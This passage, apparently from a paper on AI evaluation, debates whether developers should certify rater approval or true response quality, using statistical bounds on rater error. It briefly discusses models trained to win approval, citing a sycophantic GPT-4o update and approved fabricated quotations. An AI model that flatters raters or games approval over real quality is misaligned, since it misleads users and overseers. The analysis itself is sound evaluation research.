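If the allowance is an assumption, the certificate should list it as one, since the error level $\delta$ covers only sampling error. If the allowance is estimated from data, the estimate has sampling error too and needs a share of the 5%. Suppose raters accept 2 of 50 responses known to be bad. The observed rate is 4%, but an upper bound with a 2.5% chance of error is 13.7%. The matching lower bound on the gold reward is 0.705, and together the two bounds guarantee an intended value of only 0.66. Passing would require measuring $f$ on several hundred responses known to be bad,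 as well as a wider margin than the running example has.

### Which quantity should the developer certify?

Some evaluators would object to any allowance because they think the gold reward is the only target that means anything in practice. They would argue that anyone can check a claim about it by repeating the procedure with the same rubric and the same kind of raters. The intended value cannot be observed, so a developer who dislikes a result can always say that the labels missed it. Expert review does not solve this problem, because it only replaces one group of raters with another. Even the "true" answers to Wen and colleagues' reading questions came from a vote among three to five people who had no time limit.

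The opposing view is that the labels should measure whether a response is good rather than whether raters approve of it, because a release rule exists to protect people from bad responses. A program that fails its tests is faulty however many raters approved it. Raters often agree with this view, since they will usually withdraw their approval of a response when shown that it contains a fabricated quotation. On this view, certifying approval for a model trained to win approval just measures the training objective again, and the sycophantic GPT-4o update would have passed.

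Defenders of the gold reward can fairly reply that if a better procedure exists, such as letting raters check quotations, the developer should adopt it and call its result the gold label. A better rubric, a longer time limit or a second reviewer can address every specific complaint about the labels. This reply answers most of the practical objection, and it is a good reason to specify the raters, the rubric and the time limit in the claim, along with the prompt population.

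Before anyone improves the labelling procedure, somebody has to suspect that raters' approval no longer tracks quality. A developer who recognises no quality beyond the label has no reason to check, and the notion of an intended value supplies one. But where people differ in their values, as the two groups of raters did over the same responses, there may be no single intended value to recover. The developer then has to decide, before any labelling starts, whose standard applies.

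The two views differ most on work that no available rater can check, even with unlimited time. An expert review would then share the raters' errors, known failures would be hard to find, and any figure for $f$ would be a guess. The developer could still certify that people approve of the responses, but nobody could justify an estimate of the responses' true reward.
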